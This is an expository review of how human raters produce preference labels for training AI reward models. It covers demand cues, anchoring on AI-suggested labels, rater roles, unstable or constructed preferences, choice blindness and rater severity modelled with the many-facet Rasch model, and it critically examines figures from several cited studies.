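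Their raters compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Each move costs a point, a coin earns one, and reaching the destination earns 50. The researchers taught everyone these values, so they knew what a rater following a given rule should choose. One rule, called partial return, adds up the points collected during the clip. Another, called regret, adds up how much each move falls short of the best available move, counting everything that could happen afterwards. In both cases the choice follows the logistic formula of the Bradley-Terry model:

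$$P_{\text{points}}(1 \text{ over } 2) = \sigma(\text{points}_1 - \text{points}_2)$$

$$P_{\text{regret}}(1 \text{ over } 2) = \sigma(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1)$$

Suppose the vehicle in clip 1 makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, while in clip 2 it makes three moves straight towards the destination and collects none. Clip 1 scores -1 and clip 2 scores -3, so a rater who counts points picks clip 1 88% of the time. But the detour in clip 1 adds six moves to the journey and collects only two coins, so clip 1 has a regret of 4 and clip 2 has a regret of zero. A rater who judges the quality of the decisions therefore picks clip 1 only 2% of the time.

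Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move raters towards each rule by showing the relevant number on the screen, by teaching raters to calculate it, or by changing only the question. The table shows the effect on the labels compared with a control group.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards counting points | Shift towards judging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's number | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
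| Taught the rule, then collected ratings in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the rule, then collected ratings in a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |
| Changed only the question, in a game with random outcomes | 10 | Not tested | Not significant |

The display experiment comes closest to an unspoken demand cue. The researchers put the number next to the clip without telling raters to use it, and the labels moved towards it. Raters may have assumed they were supposed to use it, or found it a convenient summary. In practice, a developer could not show such a number, because calculating it requires the values that the labels are meant to reveal. But rating screens can show other things, and raters may treat whatever is on the screen as relevant.

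Training raters had strong effects within one game, but the researchers also changed the question to match the training, so the effects can't be attributed to training alone. When raters had to learn a new game after learning the regret rule, the shift disappeared. These raters reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to count points. Raters without any training were also already fairly close to the regret rule, which left less room for improvement.

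Changing the question did much less. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved raters slightly towards counting points. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect. In the game with random outcomes, the researchers also asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping raters would weigh the points collected together with the vehicle's final position, but the labels moved significantly towards the regret rule. Developers therefore can't assume that raters will interpret a reworded question as intended.

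Most of the groups were tiny, and the statistical tests compared individual labels, so nine people counted as several hundred observations. Labels from the same person tend to resemble each other, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The tasks were also sequential games, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between these rules mostly disappear when a rater judges a single chatbot reply, because there is no series of moves to evaluate.

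Their results also show that compliance doesn't guarantee a better reward model. In most conditions, steering the raters helped the algorithm learn rewards that led to near-optimal play. But after raters had learned to count points, the algorithm learned worse rewards, even though their labels matched the assumed rule better than the control group's did. The researchers attribute this to a technical difficulty in recovering the underlying values from such labels.

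### Labels suggested by an AI

A ready-made answer is a much stronger cue. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 people to label the themes in quotations from community conversations, such as whether a speaker mentioned family as a reason to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Five raters read each quotation. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels that a language model had proposed.

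When the five raters did not see GPT-4's suggested labels, a majority of them applied about 40% of those labels to the main set of quotations. When they saw the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The rate at which all five agreed with GPT-4's labels rose from 8% to 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted on the screen. Raters took no less time with the suggestions and failed simple comprehension checks about as often, so they had not obviously stopped paying attention. They also felt more confident in their answers.

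Unaided raters found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 quotations, while raters who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text found it in 19. GPT-4 also looked far more accurate when Schroeder and colleagues graded it against labels it had influenced, with its average score rising from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving all raters the same suggestions also makes them agree more, so a developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality would see an improvement whether or not the labels had become more accurate.

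Schroeder and colleagues explain the shift by anchoring, the tendency of a first plausible answer to pull later judgments towards it. Anchoring can happen even if raters have no belief about what anyone wants. Under a demand explanation, raters accept the suggestions because they think the researchers consider them correct or want them confirmed. A third possibility is that raters treated the suggestions as evidence, much like a colleague's opinion.

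Some raters saw the suggestions under the heading "Suggested tags:" and others under "Suggested tags from AI:". If raters were deferring to the researchers, naming an AI as the source might have made them accept fewer suggestions, yet acceptance was high under both headings. This is only weak evidence for anchoring, because the researchers had still chosen to display the suggestions, and raters could take this as an endorsement. A better test would be to tell some raters that the researchers expect most of the suggestions to be wrong. If those raters' labels still moved towards the suggestions, demand would be an unlikely explanation.

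None of these experiments involved comparing chatbot responses, and there appears to be no published experiment that randomly varied demand cues while raters did so. A developer could easily run one by giving all raters the same written standard, showing half of them worked examples in which warm answers win and the other half examples in which terse answers win, and then having everyone compare the same pairs. Until someone does this, estimates of demand effects in preference data rest on analogy with bargaining games, grid worlds and surveys. The bargaining and suggestion experiments make it likely that some cues in a rater's job matter, but they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in preference data.

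### When following the guidelines is a bias

Even that experiment would not settle whether the raters' labels were errors, because a developer who wants warm answers might be glad to find that the examples had worked. In the earlier example, a user asks whether to quit a job and gets one blunt answer and one warm answer. Suppose a rater thinks the blunt answer gives better advice but picks the warm one because the guidelines seem to favour warmth. Whether this label is an error depends on the rater's role, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three possible roles.

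Under the extension model, raters apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. The label is correct if the developer would also have chosen the warm answer. OpenAI's InstructGPT project worked largely this way. The researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the language model to their own preferences, and they selected and instructed the raters accordingly.

Under the evidence model, raters provide independent information about something, such as whether a claim is true or what the public finds offensive. Raters who guess what the developer wants distort that information, because their labels reflect the guess instead of their own judgment. Adding more raters also helps little if they all make the same guess. Anthropic's early work was closer to this model, since its researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and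 did not filter raters by agreement.

Under the authority model, raters have a say because they represent the people the system will affect, as a jury or small legislature might. A rater who defers to the developer hands the decision back to the company that was supposed to give it up. Few ordinary labelling projects could fit this model, since it requires a random or representative group of raters and a developer who agrees to respect their decisions.

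Whether a choice counts as good work or bias can therefore depend on the project. In the formula for demand in a paired comparison, the extension model moves part of the latent demand $d$ into the quality score $q$. If the construct is "what the developer would choose", a rater's belief about the developer's taste is part of the signal where it is correct and error only where it is mistaken.

That mistaken part may be large. The warm examples in the guidelines might have been an accident, or the developer might like warmth in a reply about grief but not in one about tax. Raters may also misjudge the kind of thing the developer wants. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* points out that a developer's preference can refer to something beyond the developer's own opinions. Suppose the developer wants accurate medical answers. A rater who chooses the answer that the developer's staff would probably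 believe has followed the staff's opinions instead of finding out whether the answer is true, as the developer wanted. In a case like this, the developer should choose raters for their medical knowledge, not their sense of the company's taste.

Demand effects can therefore still do harm under the extension model, and some become harder to detect. A developer that tests raters against its own answers will catch those who misread its taste on the test items, but it will miss those who have learned to imitate its answers on familiar questions without understanding the reasons for them.

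Many projects never decide what role raters should play. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether a rater should apply company policy, community standards or personal judgment. If raters decide this differently, the data will mix answers to different questions, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* suggests that this may explain some of the low agreement between raters. Anthropic gave its raters more freedom but ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which let the researchers' views influence the ratings after all. The paper calls such conflicts self-defeating, though it treats these as minor and accepts that the channel may have been necessary.

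A company might also mislead the public by saying that its model reflects what people prefer, when its raters were following the company's own ranking of priorities. The company would then seem to share responsibility for the model's behaviour with raters who had little freedom to choose. Mercor's sample guidelines both describe the project as a study of what people prefer and fix the order of the criteria in advance.

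The paper's main recommendation is to split the judgment into parts and decide what raters are for in each. A developer could ask trained contractors whether a response follows company policy, ask doctors whether its medical claims are true, and ask a representative sample of the public whether it is offensive. Each group would need its own checks. Testing contractors against the developer's answers makes sense for policy, but testing the public sample this way would remove the disagreement the developer set out to measure.

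This is a sensible way to decide which kinds of compliance count as errors, but the argument is philosophical and relies on published descriptions of labelling projects. Nobody has yet shown that raters keep the roles separate. The grid-world experiments give some reason to doubt that they do, because changing the question had weak and sometimes unintended effects. A rater who has spent weeks learning what the company wants may keep answering that way even when asked "What do you think?"

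## Answers given without a settled preference

Asking raters for their opinion assumes that they already have one. The political scientist Philip Converse cast doubt on this assumption in 1964, when he compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, a person's earlier answer poorly predicted the later one, and many people seemed to be answering at random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

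Suppose 60% of raters have a settled view about two chatbot responses and always make the same choice, while the other 40% flip a coin. If the developer shows everyone the pair again, the first 60% will repeat their choice, and so will half of the rest:

$$\text{share who repeat their choice} = 0.6 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.4 = 0.8$$

Raters who have no view and answer at random will repeat their choice half the time, so even if 80% of raters repeat their choice, as many as 40% may have no view. If 80% of the raters with a view prefer response A, the random answers from the other 40% of raters reduce A's share of the vote from 80% to 68%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two responses' scores then falls from 1.39 to 0.75. Purely random answers like these weaken the measured preference but don't reverse it.

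Answers from people with no view may still follow a pattern. The psychologist Jon Krosnick argued that such people answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that they save effort by satisficing, the shortcut-taking described earlier. A rater might pick whichever response looks more thorough, and if many raters do the same, their labels will share a bias. Raters who have an opinion can satisfice too, for example when they are tired.

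The psychologist Paul Slovic studied people who form a real preference only while answering. He and Sarah Lichtenstein found in 1971 that people sometimes choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. Choosing and pricing apparently bring different features to mind, so neither answer simply reflects a preference people already had. In the job example, a rater might prefer the warm reply after reading several messages from distressed users, and the blunt reply after an hour of checking facts.

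Ghafouri and colleagues discuss a reasonable defence of training on such answers. A rater who prefers A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can learn it as one. They accept this defence when the context changes how much weight the rater gives to legitimate considerations, but not when the choice has no basis or depends on something the model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the responses.

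### Telling these answers apart

Developers can't tell from a single label which of these processes produced it. They need to see how the rater responds to the same pair again, or to a slightly altered version of it.

| What lies behind the label | What the rater does on seeing the pair again | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| No view | Often changes the answer | Retest the rater and offer a "no preference" option |
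| A shortcut | Repeats the shortcut | Reverse the order of the responses |
| A preference formed on the spot | May change the answer if the context changes | Reword the question or change the preceding items |
| Carelessness | Makes occasional errors | Include pairs with an obvious answer |
| A different reading of "helpful" | Usually repeats the answer | Ask what the rater takes the word to mean |
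| Genuine disagreement with other raters | Usually repeats the answer | Check that the raters agree on what the question means |

Genuine disagreement is easy to find. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and score their responses. Some participants wanted an AI that sounded human, while others wanted one that didn't pretend to be. These two groups would often choose different responses however carefully they read them.

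Such disagreement is harder to distinguish from the different readings of "helpful" described earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking for what psychometricians call differential item functioning. A researcher would match nurses and engineers who score most responses similarly, then check whether they still differ on, say, reassuring medical answers. If they do, the two groups may understand the question differently, or they may value reassurance differently. A developer can fix a misunderstanding by rewriting the instructions, but rewriting them to remove a real difference in values would impose one side's view.

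### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues analysed two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, to see how often raters contradict themselves. PRISM participants wrote their own messages and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see, and gave them no guidelines about what made a response good. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States score the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be if an AI answered them helpfully.

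Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated. To measure similarity, they used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close the lists were. The similarity cutoff was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in raters' scores.

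| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ratings compared | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistency rate of the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in points | 23.7 | 16.3 |

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had both the same prompt and the same response. In most of the others, the rater gave different scores to different answers, as raters are supposed to do.

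The median rater's rate of 56.4% has a similar problem. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues apply the same 0.9 cutoff to PRISM and count 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. They don't explain why these figures are so much higher than 683 pairs and 19.9%, but PRISM's design may be the reason. Participants scored up to four models' answers to each opening message and two answers to each later one, which creates up to about 67,000 pairs of answers to the same message. Most of the 43,933 are probably such pairs. The 56.4% is so close to 54.9% that it probably comes from this larger set, in which case it is little evidence of whether people contradict themselves.

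The 673 comparisons in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves say that four of these pairs differ in ways that should affect the score. For example, one prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the other in its pair asks the same about 14-to-16-year-olds. These four pairs account for about two thirds of the 240 inconsistencies.

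The other three pairs are a better test, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in each pair asked for the same thing in different words. Across these pairs, 29% of the differences were larger than 15 points and 17% were larger than 30. Some of this could be imprecise use of the slider. If a rater with a settled view places the slider with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points, two scores will differ by more than 15 points 29% of the time, as observed, but by more than 30 only 3% of the time, rather than the observed 17%.

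Random lapses of attention don't explain the large differences well either. Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed at least one of three attention checks. This would not have caught everyone, since a rater who lapsed on one item in ten would still pass all three checks 73% of the time. But lapses should affect all pairs about equally, and the share of raters who scored a pair more than 30 points apart differed between pairs. It was 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software, and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person scored one of the reactor requests 100 and the other 0.

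Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these large differences as constructed preferences, because the raters seem to have reacted to the wording. This is plausible, but raters may also have missed that the technical requests were equivalent, or disagreed that they were. Two reactor prompts received average scores of 79.6 and 64.7. The more alarming prompt mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other mentioned maximising power output. A rater who knows little about reactors might reasonably see a difference, or might have no real view about either.

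Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people about wording, but the results are hard to reconcile. The average score shifted by 17.7 points across two pairs of prompts, yet only two participants (about 13%) moved by 15 points or more on either pair.

### Identical answers, different scores

To rule out differences in wording, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM data to 44 cases in which the same person gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The researchers then judged what kind of answer each case reflected, considering the type of exchange, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether the response could be evaluated in conflicting ways, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

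| Type of exchange | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Misreading or confusion | Real but unsettled view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political questions | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests to write or produce something | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
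| All | 44 | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

One person said "Hello", the model offered to help, and the person scored this reply 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because they can't think of a preference that would produce such scores. They call another case a constructed preference, in which a rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. They attribute a third case to misreading, because the rater scored a reply 47 once and 1 another time even though it only repeated the user's question.

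The design of the PRISM rating screen could explain some cases more simply. Kirk and colleagues found a spike of scores at exactly 50, which they attribute to people not moving the slider. Four of Ghafouri and colleagues' nine cases include a score of 50, and one of these is the greeting. From the second message on, participants also saw two responses from the same model side by side. If these were identical, a participant might have scored one and ignored the other, so some repeats may come from the same occasion.

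This can't fully explain the greeting, because the scores of 10 and 100 remain. But participants could use the slider to pick a partner as well as to judge quality, because the model they scored highest in the opening turn answered the rest of the conversation. A friendly greeting might also deserve a high score at the start of a conversation and a low one in the middle. The three scores make three pairs, with differences of 40, 50 and 90, so this one person may account for three of the 44 cases.

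Ghafouri and colleagues used the type of exchange to decide the classification, so some link between the two was inevitable. This weakens their argument that the strong link shows their categories are meaningful. They also examined only inconsistent cases, so the 57% is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among preference labels. Only four of the cases concerned ethics or politics, and none of those was a non-attitude, so the cases do not support their claim that the problem is common for the value judgments that matter most for AI alignment. Greetings may dominate because models often repeat them word for word.

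### Consistency or strictness?

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the verdicts that a developer would take from the data. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, keeping only theme labels on which three language models agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores}}$$

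where each random set contains as many scores as the theme does. A ratio of 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do across random prompts, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm than the other half. Raters with higher inconsistency ratios tended to give lower average harm scores (correlation of -0.65). The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters make the pooled data too permissive, and report that keeping only the consistent half reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

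If a rater scores everything between 90 and 100, their scores on two prompts can never differ by more than 10 points, so the rater looks consistent whether or not the scores reflect a settled view. The denominator of the ratio handles the simplest version of this problem, because such a rater's random sets will also vary little, but it doesn't fully correct for scores that pile up at the top of the scale.

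Suppose two raters agree perfectly about which prompts are worse and never change their minds, but the strict rater scores every prompt 40 points higher than the lenient one, up to the maximum of 100.

| | Five prompts on one theme | Five other prompts | Average score | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 40 | 1.00 |
| Strict rater | 60, 80, 100, 100, 100 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 74 | 0.68 |

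The strict rater looks more consistent only because the three worst prompts all received the maximum score. Scores can also cluster at zero, which would make some lenient raters look consistent, so this effect may not explain the whole correlation. Ghafouri and colleagues could have estimated its contribution by comparing raters with similar average scores, but their appendices include no such comparison.

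The ratio also penalizes raters for varying their scores within a theme, even when the prompts differ in harm. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to range from harmless to clearly harmful prompts, so a careful rater should give some prompts on self-harm much higher scores than others. A rater who recoils from the topic and scores them all 95 would get a better ratio. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, themes accounted for about half of the variance in the ratio and raters for only about a ninth, which suggests that much of the variance depends on which prompts a theme contains.

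The 18.6% figure also seems too high. For each prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. According to their appendix, using only the consistent half of the raters reversed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the inconsistent half reversed it for 11. The 18.6% figure appears to combine both sets of reversals, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Dropping the more lenient half of the raters is also likely to reverse some verdicts, especially in a dataset that Li and colleagues deliberately filled with borderline prompts.

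The same data contain signs of stable judgments. Most raters had an average inconsistency ratio below 1, meaning their scores varied less within themes than across random prompts. Li and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 predicted a person's scores better from that person's other scores (average error of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1) than from pooled scores (0.25). Some of this improvement may come from learning how strict each person is, but the improvement would be hard to explain if most answers were random.

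Ghafouri and colleagues write in their final abstract that annotation responses often fail to reflect genuine preferences. In the abstract in the ICML conference listing, they say only that the assumption that responses reflect genuine preferences "warrants systematic examination". Their evidence supports this milder claim better.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness. In later work on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

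In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the method to preference labelling. Fifty people from Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short responses from a public Anthropic dataset. Ten of these choices were each followed by a new page that showed one response alone, under a heading stating that the participant had chosen it as the better one, and asked for a written explanation. In four of the ten cases, the page showed the response the participant had rejected.

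Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Of the 50 participants, 39 objected to none. One participant chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star", then, after the swap, defended the other response as specific and accurate, although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant's explanation mentioned it, so the 91% includes people who noticed but said nothing. Nine participants never objected but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have trusted the page over their own memory, or thought it wasn't their place to complain. Wu argues that demand characteristics can't explain the result, but being told what they chose puts some pressure on people to go along with it, and the experiment did not vary that pressure.

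The explanations suggest that many participants remembered their choice. Language models, with some manual checking, sorted the explanations by which response they described. In 34.5% of the swapped cases, the explanation matched the response the participant had chosen. These people may have written from memory without reading the page. Another 35.5% of the explanations were too vague to match either response. Participants clearly defended the substituted response in only 21% of the swapped cases.

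The result is also weak evidence of how many preference labels are wrong. The website recorded each choice before making the swap, so the original label was unaffected. Someone could choose for good reasons and then forget which of two unfamiliar paragraphs they had picked. The 91% therefore measures weak memory, weak commitment or reluctance to object, and doesn't show what share of labels are wrong. Wu argues that people who notice a swap but don't object still corrupt the training signal. That would be true if a software fault reversed their labels and the developer relied on them to spot it, but it isn't true of a label that nobody has changed. Wu does corrupt labels deliberately in separate experiments on reward models, and also tests whether language models used as judges notice a swap.

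The study does give developers a reason to be careful with written explanations. Many labelling projects ask for them, as Mercor's sample guidelines do, and a sensible explanation can look like proof that the rater had a sensible reason. Wu found that when raters didn't notice their choice had been swapped, their explanations were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. Showing raters a mistaken record of their choices may also influence their later choices. In follow-up work, Johansson and colleagues found that people who had been tricked into a preference carried it over to new choices between faces.

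### Whether choosing between two responses is easier

PRISM and PluriHarms both collected scores, while most reward models learn from choices between responses. Choosing can be much easier than scoring. If one response answers the question and the other gets it wrong, raters can pick the right one without a settled view of what makes a response helpful. Their choices may also be more consistent than their scores. The person who scored the answer about Kanye West 87 and then 54 would have preferred it both times to an answer they scored 30.

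Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but argue that developers increasingly ask about political neutrality, harm, emotional support and controversial advice, where people are less likely to have a settled view. This is reasonable, but their analyses don't test it because none involves a choice between two responses.

The way developers collect comparisons partly supports their reply. OpenAI had its InstructGPT raters rank several responses from one model, and such responses are often close. In PRISM, two responses from the same model were more alike in style and content than responses from different models, and participants gave them more similar scores. Easy comparisons are also less useful to developers, who could often have predicted the answer.

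Wu's participants matched the original labels in Anthropic's dataset 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Non-attitudes could explain this, but so could different interpretations of "better" or real differences in taste. Showing people the same pairs again a week later, in the opposite order and with a "no preference" option, would help distinguish unstable choices from stable disagreements. Wu lists retesting as future work.

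## Severity, scale use, position and drift

Even after raters have made up their minds about an answer, they differ in how they turn that judgment into a score or a choice. Two raters may both think an answer is decent, yet one gives it 6 out of 7 and the other gives it 4. Exam boards faced this problem long before AI developers did, so most of the terms and statistical models come from research on essay marking.

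The table shows how six raters might score the same five chatbot responses on a scale from 1 to 7. Responses 2 and 4 give medical advice. The first row contains the scores the responses deserve, which nobody knows in practice.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Response 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Leniency | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
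| Central tendency | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Restriction of range | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Inconsistency | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Bias against medical answers | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The severe and lenient raters each shift every score by a constant amount, so they still put the responses in the right order. Raters who show central tendency avoid leaving the middle of the scale. Restriction of range is a broader term for using only a narrow band of scores, anywhere on the scale. Both produce ties, which hide real differences between responses. The inconsistent rater has the correct average but gets the order wrong. The last rater is harsh only towards medical answers, a pattern psychometricians call differential rater functioning.

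Well-trained raters can differ little in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, reports that two trained people who marked the same student essays differed by about 1% of the score range, while the harshest and most generous of 11 language models were 15% to 33% apart. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, expect rater effects to be a bigger problem in AI labelling than in educational testing. Testing companies use very large pools of experienced raters, whereas AI developers often hire smaller, temporary groups in which a few unusual raters can shift the results.

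### The many-facet Rasch model

To separate the quality of a response from the strictness of whoever rated it, psychometricians use the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989. Wang, Wu and Qiu (2025), in *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment*, give its simplest form, for raters who can only pass or fail something:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma(\theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j)$$

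Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of response $n$, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of criterion $i$ (accuracy may be harder to pass than politeness), and $\rho_j$ is the severity of rater $j$. $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley-Terry model. All three quantities are on the same scale, so one extra unit of rater severity exactly offsets one extra unit of response quality.

For scales with more than two points, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use this version:

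$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

$P_{nijk}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives response $n$ a score of $k$ on criterion $i$, so the left side is the log-odds of that score compared with the score just below it. The new term, $\tau_{jk}$, is a threshold that measures how hard it is to move rater $j$ up from score $k-1$ to score $k$. Simpler versions use the same thresholds for all raters.

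Thresholds allow the model to represent central tendency. Suppose two equally severe raters use a three-point scale and see a good response, for which $\theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j$ is 2. The first rater has thresholds of -1 and 1 and gives the response the top score 72% of the time. The second rater has thresholds of -3 and 3, so a response usually has to be awful to get a 1 and superb to get a 3. This rater gives the same response the top score 27% of the time and the middle score 73%.

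Software estimates all these quantities together by searching for the values that make the observed scores most probable. This only works if raters score some of the same responses. If only one rater scores a batch and the scores are low, the data can't show whether the rater was severe or the responses were bad.

The model also measures severity only relative to other raters, so it can't detect or correct a bias they all share, such as a preference for long answers.

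The standard version also assumes that all raters are equally good at telling strong responses from weak ones. Wang, Wu and Qiu point out that two raters who pass the same share of the work receive the same severity estimate, even if one passes the best half and the other passes the worst half. Later versions add a term for discrimination, which is how sharply a rater's scores respond to differences in quality.

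### When severity cancels and when it returns

Suppose response A has a quality of 1.0, response B has a quality of 0.5, and the criterion has a difficulty of zero. A rater with a severity of 1.0 passes A with a probability of 0.50, since $\sigma(1.0 - 1.0) = 0.50$. A more lenient rater, with a severity of -0.5, passes B with a probability of 0.73, since $\sigma(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.73$. The worse response is more likely to pass because its rater is more lenient.

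Now suppose the developer turns these ratings into preference labels. Whenever one response passes and the other fails, the one that passed goes into the data as the preferred response. If rater 1 scores A and rater 2 scores B, the chance that A is the winner is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big((\theta_A - \rho_1) - (\theta_B - \rho_2)\big)$$

When the same person scores both responses, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are equal and cancel, leaving $\sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B)$, the Bradley-Terry model. If a different person scores each response, the difference in their severity remains in the formula.

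| Who scores A | Who scores B | A passes | B passes | A wins, if only one passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe rater | Severe rater | 50% | 38% | 62% |
| Lenient rater | Lenient rater | 82% | 73% | 62% |
| Severe rater | Lenient rater | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| Lenient rater | Severe rater | 82% | 38% | 88% |

If responses are assigned to the two raters at random, the last two rows roughly balance and A wins about 60% of the time. Severity then acts mostly as noise and shrinks the apparent gap between the responses from 0.5 to about 0.4. It becomes a bias when assignment is not random. If a strict team scores most of one model's responses and a generous team scores most of another's, the second model will look better than it is, however many responses they score.

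A direct comparison by one rater avoids all of this, which is a good reason to collect preferences rather than scores. But, as with demand effects, it removes only what the rater applies equally to both responses. It also doesn't correct for poor discrimination. If a rater is only half as sensitive to quality, A beats B 56% of the time instead of 62%.

A five-point scale can also be too coarse to record differences that raters see. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters score two responses from 1 to 5 and then say which they preferred and how strongly. When the two responses had the same helpfulness score, the raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. In early experiments, Bradley-Terry reward models trained on preferences derived from the scores were also worse than those trained on preferences collected directly. The same people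 supplied the scores and the preferences, so differences in severity between raters probably weren't the reason.

### Rater effects in labelling data

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to data from one of OpenAI's early RLHF projects. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from people, simple rules and various language models. Most raters had severity estimates near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three others tended to be severe. One of the severe raters, R10, also showed strong central tendency.

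Many of the raters rarely used the lower part of the scale, and 7 was a common score, especially for accuracy and coherence. This may be because the summaries were good, or because the raters could not tell the upper scores apart. Either way, agreement is hard to interpret, because raters who give nearly every summary a 7 will often agree whatever the summary is like. When two people scored the same summary for accuracy, they gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time, but weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was only 0.50. For coherence, weighted kappa was 0.31.

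The adjustment changed the ranking of the systems. On raw averages, a model that had learned from reference summaries scored higher than the best of OpenAI's models trained on human feedback. A statistical model without rater terms reversed their order, and the many-facet model changed the ranking further. Much of the reordering probably comes from features of the statistical models other than their rater corrections, such as how they treat a scale on which so many scores are 7. Most raters scored every system's summary of each article they worked on, so their severity should have lowered all the systems' scores about equally, and the first reversal happened before any correction for raters. The estimates for individual raters and systems rest on small samples.

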